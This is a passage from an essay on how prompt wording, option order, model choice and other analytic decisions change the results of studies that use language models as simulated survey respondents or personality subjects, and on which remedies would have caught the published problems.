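The eight invented scores average −2.0, and their squared distances from that average add up to 30. Scores average −3.5 with the first wording and −0.5 with the second, each 1.5 from the overall average. Wording therefore accounts for 8 × 1.5² = 18 of the 30, so $\eta^2$ is 18/30 = 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.27 for the model and 0.07 for the order. The remaining 0.07 comes from an interaction between wording and model, since changing the wording moves model Q's score by four points but model P's by two.

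A large $\eta^2$ doesn't mean a choice can change the conclusion. If all eight scores were three points further left, wording would still account for 60% of the variation, but every score would be on the left. The share also depends on which options the researcher includes. If the two wordings were closer in meaning and their averages differed by 0.6 points instead of three, wording's share would fall to about 6% and the model's would rise to 63%, even though the difference between the two models stayed the same.

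The best-known specification curve concerns a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 specifications and found that the claim depended on decisions such as whether to remove outliers. They plotted only 250 of the specifications, because a reader can hardly connect a result to the choices behind it when all 1,728 are shown. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, use this example to show how hard such graphs are to read.

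A multiverse analysis can also strengthen a claim. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde and colleagues reran a study that linked countries' trade with China to how much their news media covered it. All 144 combinations of decisions gave an effect in the original direction, although some of the uncertainty intervals included zero.

### Hundreds of ways to simulate a respondent

Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026), in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, applied the method to models that play survey respondents. They varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the style of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the question), the temperature and the number of worked examples. The resulting grid had 2,592 cells across six models, and they report results for 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies.

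The difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans kept its direction in 95% of cases on two questions and 83% on the third. The threshold for chance, estimated from shuffled data, was about 49%. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues consider well posed, however, the simulated difference was apparently 1.71 to 2.17 times the real one. Bisbee and colleagues likewise found that ChatGPT exaggerated the influence of party.

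Which choice mattered most depended on the question. On gun control, the question's framing explained the largest share of the variation ($\eta^2$ = 0.160), followed by the model (0.065). On the other two questions, the model mattered most. If the set of specifications was roughly balanced, the six choices taken one at a time explain at most 0.160 + 5 × 0.065 = 0.485 of the variation on gun control, so combinations of choices and random variation must account for more than half. A researcher who varied only one choice at a time could miss much of the effect of combinations.

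Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, got less stable results than Crainic and colleagues, but also set the models a harder task, which was to reproduce how people's answers relate to one another. Crainic and colleagues tested whether a partisan gap was in the right direction.

In his first study, nine models imitated 85 people who had answered two short questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. He varied the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt, and whether the model saw the items together or separately, which gave 252 setups. The real people's scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26. Among the simulated people, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the setups. When only the temperature changed,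 for GPT-3.5 with full personal details and one item per prompt, the correlation was 0.17, 0.00, 0.24 and −0.18 at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

Some of this variation is noise. With 85 people, a correlation of 0.26 has a standard error of about 0.10. Noise alone would put the most extreme of some 230 results roughly 0.3 from the average, so it can't explain a range from −0.40 to 0.78. But the typical specification did about as well as could be expected with such a small sample. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people in half, the correlations in the two halves differed by a median of 0.24, close to the models' median error of 0.26.

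No specification was best on every measure. Those that ranked people more accurately on the first questionnaire tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the two questionnaires. This makes it hard to recommend a standard prompt, because the best prompt for one purpose can be poor for another.

Cummins's second study returned to the most demanding test in Argyle and colleagues' paper, in which GPT-3 predicted one survey answer from a person's other answers. He used the first 500 respondents with complete data, four newer models and 66 specifications, of which 53 produced enough answers to analyse. For each of these, he compared how strongly pairs of answers were related among real people and in the simulated data. The correlation between the two sets of values ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. For GPT-3's original answers, it was 0.72.

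Among specifications with at least 100 complete respondents, scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.78, so the top score of 0.84 must rest on fewer than 100 of the 500 people and needs some caution. That range is still wide enough for one researcher to call the method promising and another to call it a failure.

The re-examination does less damage to the claim about GPT-3 itself. Argyle and colleagues had reported an average difference in which positive and negative errors could cancel out. Cummins instead averaged the size of the errors, which came to only 0.05 for GPT-3's original answers. None of the 53 newer specifications had an average error below 0.08. These results show that GPT-3's success doesn't extend to later chatbots, but Cummins did not test GPT-3 under other prompts, so they don't show that a different prompt would have changed GPT-3's result.

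### The cases compared

| Claim | Choice varied | Outcome | Did the first authors vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and Alpaca have a stable personality (Jiang and colleagues) | Prompt wording | ChatGPT's extraversion score moved by up to two points, perhaps partly through a scoring error | No, they used one prompt per model |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo's Big Five scores are reliable (Huang and colleagues) | 2,500 settings | Scores clustered in one region | Yes, but not the mix of forward- and reverse-keyed items |
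| ChatGPT sides with Democrats (Motoki and colleagues) | Order of the parties | ChatGPT sided with whichever party came first 81% of the time in an informal test | No, the Democrat always came first |
| GPT-3.5 is on the libertarian left (several PCT studies) | Wording of the opening question | The score moved by up to three points but stayed in the same quadrant | Only three of 12 articles went beyond repeating one prompt |
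| Newer models lean left (Törnberg and Schimmel) | Politics of the asker | Five of six models crossed the PCT's midpoint for a conservative | Yes, it was their own test |
| Base models resemble poorer and moderate Americans (Santurkar and colleagues) | All option orders, averaged | Answers became almost even, and the resemblance followed how divided each group was | In part, with one random order per question |
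| Human feedback moves models towards liberals (Santurkar and colleagues) | Option order | The gap between liberals and conservatives remained | Yes |
| GPT-3 reproduces relations between people's answers (Argyle and colleagues) | Model, temperature, prompt and personal details | The match ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 in newer models | The newer models did not exist yet |
| GPT-4o values lives unequally by country (Mazeika and colleagues) | A neutral option | GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair | No, though they varied labels, wording and language |
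| Llama 2 has moral preferences about whom a car should spare (Takemoto) | Option labels | Almost every preference reversed | His set of dilemmas was not balanced against position |

Claims held up better when the researchers had varied the important choice themselves. But researchers seldom publish a claim that their own check has just refuted, so this difference isn't good evidence that such checks make a paper reliable. We also can't estimate from the table how often published results fail, because people tend to re-examine surprising or famous claims.

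"Prompt sensitivity" could mean that a score changes in size, a difference disappears or a preference reverses. The original conclusion still partly holds only in the first case.

### Picking a result or inheriting a prompt

A researcher might try several prompts and publish the one with the most interesting result, or might copy the prompt everyone else uses and never try another. The published result depends on one prompt in both cases, but only in the first has the researcher picked among results.

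To show that researchers selected a favorable result, a critic needs direct evidence, such as records of unreported runs or a difference between a registered plan and the published analysis. None of the re-examinations above has such evidence. A published result at the far end of a specification curve would be a reason to investigate. GPT-3's average error of 0.05 is smaller than all 53 of Cummins's average errors, but the differences in models and in the number of respondents are a more likely explanation than selection.

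Vaccaro shows how easily researchers could choose which results to report. She tested language models for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it. Across 2,430 specifications, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. She points out that a researcher could report consistent human-like anchoring in three models from different companies, which would sound like a robustness check, while leaving out most of the results. This is good evidence that researchers could report selectively, but it doesn't show how many have done so.

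There is much better evidence that researchers inherited methods from earlier work, because papers usually state where their methods come from. The PCT articles that Röttger and colleagues reviewed all used the same questionnaire, and most also forced the model to choose an answer. Many survey studies start from the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues collected. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) analyses 63,700 answers from seven models. It takes its five-point scale and scoring from the questionnaire it uses, and notes that both match earlier audits by Rozado and by Hartmann and colleagues. It also concentrates on two of its political axes because those audits used them.

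Researchers have a good reason to use the same scale, since results on different scales are hard to compare. But if a shared scale or prompt has a flaw, every study that uses it will have the same flaw. Readers who count papers will then take the studies' agreement as confirmation, even though the flaw could have produced it.

*Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) suggests why researchers borrow so much of their methods. They have to choose a prompt, a model, the generation settings and a way of extracting the answer, with little general guidance on any of them. Comparing several prompts finds only the best of those the researcher thought of. Papers also often leave out how they extracted the answers, so a team that copies a published method may unknowingly change that step.

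### The critics' choices

The people who re-examine a claim also choose which models to test, what to vary and how much change counts as failure. They have an incentive to find that a famous result is unreliable, because such findings are attractive to publish. Shu and colleagues set their threshold for consistency after seeing the results. To show that the choice of scale could manipulate an evaluation, Khan and colleagues chose one that did. They openly presented this as a case study, but it doesn't show how GPT-4o would respond to most other reasonable formats.

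Some of Cummins's 252 specifications are poor. In 84 of them, the prompt contained no details about the person, so it was the same for all 85 people and the model could rank them only by chance. Some of the failures in his ranking test therefore come from prompts that couldn't have worked. Another 30 specifications gave the model some details but used a temperature of 1.5, at which some models produced nonsense. Together, the two groups make up 45% of the set. Cummins did exclude specifications with too few usable answers, and the wide range of correlations remained when he looked only at those with a temperature of zero.

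Letting critics remove every specification that looks poor would bring back the original problem of researchers choosing which results to keep. The best specification in Cummins's second study used a temperature of 1.5, so a researcher who had ruled out high temperatures beforehand would have missed it. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde and colleagues acknowledge that choosing which combinations to include is a researcher degree of freedom.

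The full range of results is also a poor measure of instability, because adding specifications can widen it but never narrow it. With normally distributed results, the expected distance from lowest to highest is about three standard deviations for ten specifications and five for a hundred. A critic who runs more specifications will report a wider range even if the model is no less stable. The standard deviation and the middle 95% of results don't have this flaw.

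### Reading the estimates or the specifications

In 2026, social scientists disagreed about the purpose of a multiverse analysis. Linde and colleagues write in *IPMAN* that one side treats the collection of estimates as meaningful in itself, while the other interprets each estimate together with the choices that produced it. A review they cite found that about a quarter of published multiverse analyses take the first approach.

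Linde and colleagues' main example is a study by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who ran 3.6 billion specifications. They counted how many results were statistically significant, and in which direction, and concluded that findings in political science are not robust. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were unjustified, for instance because they violated the assumptions of regression analysis, and that removing most of these made the results more stable. Ganslmeier and Vlandas responded by emphasising that the method identifies which decisions matter, which Linde and colleagues see as a move towards the second approach.

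The invented table of eight scores, 75% of which are on the left, shows why counting can mislead. If the researcher adds two near-synonyms of the second wording and they produce the same scores as that wording, ten of the 16 specifications are on the left. The share has fallen to 63%, although neither model has changed. The 83–95% in Crainic and colleagues' study likewise describes their particular grid and isn't the probability that a simulated partisan gap is in the right direction.

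For most of the claims in the table above, reading the specifications is more informative than noting that the results varied. In Motoki and colleagues' prompt, the order of the parties affected the answers, so the next researcher knows what to change. Knowing only that ChatGPT's score varied would leave almost any explanation possible.

However, a spread of results means something different for language models than it does in a study of hurricanes. Different statistical analyses of the same hurricane deaths are competing estimates of one fact, so most of them must be wrong. With language models, different prompts produce different behaviour, and users phrase their questions in many ways. If GPT-3.5 agrees with a statement under one wording and disagrees under another, both answers are facts about GPT-3.5. An average over many wordings could usefully describe what users see if the wordings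 appeared in roughly the proportions in which people use them, but no multiverse described here meets that condition. Choices about scoring are more like the hurricane case, because a scorer who forgets to reverse the reverse-keyed items has made a mistake.

### Which remedies would have caught which cases?

Presenting the options in balanced orders takes little work. It would have shown early that some base models chose option A almost regardless of the statement, that nearly even survey answers only looked like agreement with divided groups, and that Llama 2's moral preferences were reversible. It would have exposed the problem with Motoki and colleagues' prompt only if they had balanced the parties as well as the statements. It does not address a tendency to agree or models that change their answers for a conservative asker.

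A neutral option would have changed the reported finding about human lives and shown how rarely some chatbots take a side on the Political Compass Test. It would not have helped with the personality claims, because those questionnaires already had a middle option. A neutral option can also hide a real lean, so reporting results with and without one is more informative than only adding it.

Preregistration means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. It mainly protects against picking, so it would have caught few of the cases in the table. Motoki and colleagues could have registered a prompt that always put the Democrat first, followed their plan exactly and published the same result. Preregistration would have been more useful for some of the critics, for instance by fixing Shu and colleagues' threshold in advance.

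Horton and colleagues object that registering a plan is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to try many versions without reporting them. But it also makes it easy to run the experiment first and register it afterwards. Her template asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the study, and to confirm that they haven't begun collecting data. Researchers could lie about both, but honest ones would have to think about how they chose their prompt.

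Her most useful proposal for the cases here is to register a set of specifications and a rule for combining their results. This would address inherited prompts as well as picking, as long as the set includes a prompt other than the inherited one. Linde and colleagues recommend registering a small set of the most important combinations, partly because running all of them is expensive.

Reporting standards make it much easier for others to catch problems. Crainic and colleagues propose a standard for reporting prompts. Most of the PCT articles left out settings such as temperature, which makes their results hard to repeat. One of Simmons and colleagues' rules for psychology would transfer well to chatbot studies. It requires researchers who exclude observations to also report the results with those observations included, so a chatbot study would have to report a score that counts refusals as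 well as one that ignores them. If Gupta and colleagues had published every answer with its score, readers could also have checked whether they reversed the scores of the reverse-keyed items.

Vaccaro argues that publishing code isn't enough, because the code shows only the choices the researchers settled on. But published code did help one critic work out which version of the prompt had produced the exchange rates for human lives.

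People found most of the problems in the table by looking for a change that would break the result. Khan and colleagues recommend making such adversarial retests a regular part of evaluation. Of the remedies here, this has the best record, since it doesn't require knowing in advance which choice will matter. But retests usually come late. Newspapers had already reported ChatGPT's liberal bias when Fraser swapped the parties, and the company may have withdrawn a model by the time a critic is ready to test it. The critic also has as much freedom to choose the test conditions as the original researchers had. If both sides agreed on the models, the variations and the threshold for failure before running the test, neither could choose them to suit the result.

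For simulated respondents, Cummins suggests a further check, borrowed from machine learning. The researcher picks the best specification using half of the human data, then tests it on the other half. In his first study, with 85 people, the chosen specification missed the human correlation by 0.003 in the first half and by 0.381 in the second. In his second, with 500, the chosen specification's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The check therefore needs a large human sample, which many users of simulated respondents hope to avoid collecting. It also requires human answers for comparison, so we can't use it to find which prompt reveals a chatbot's own personality.
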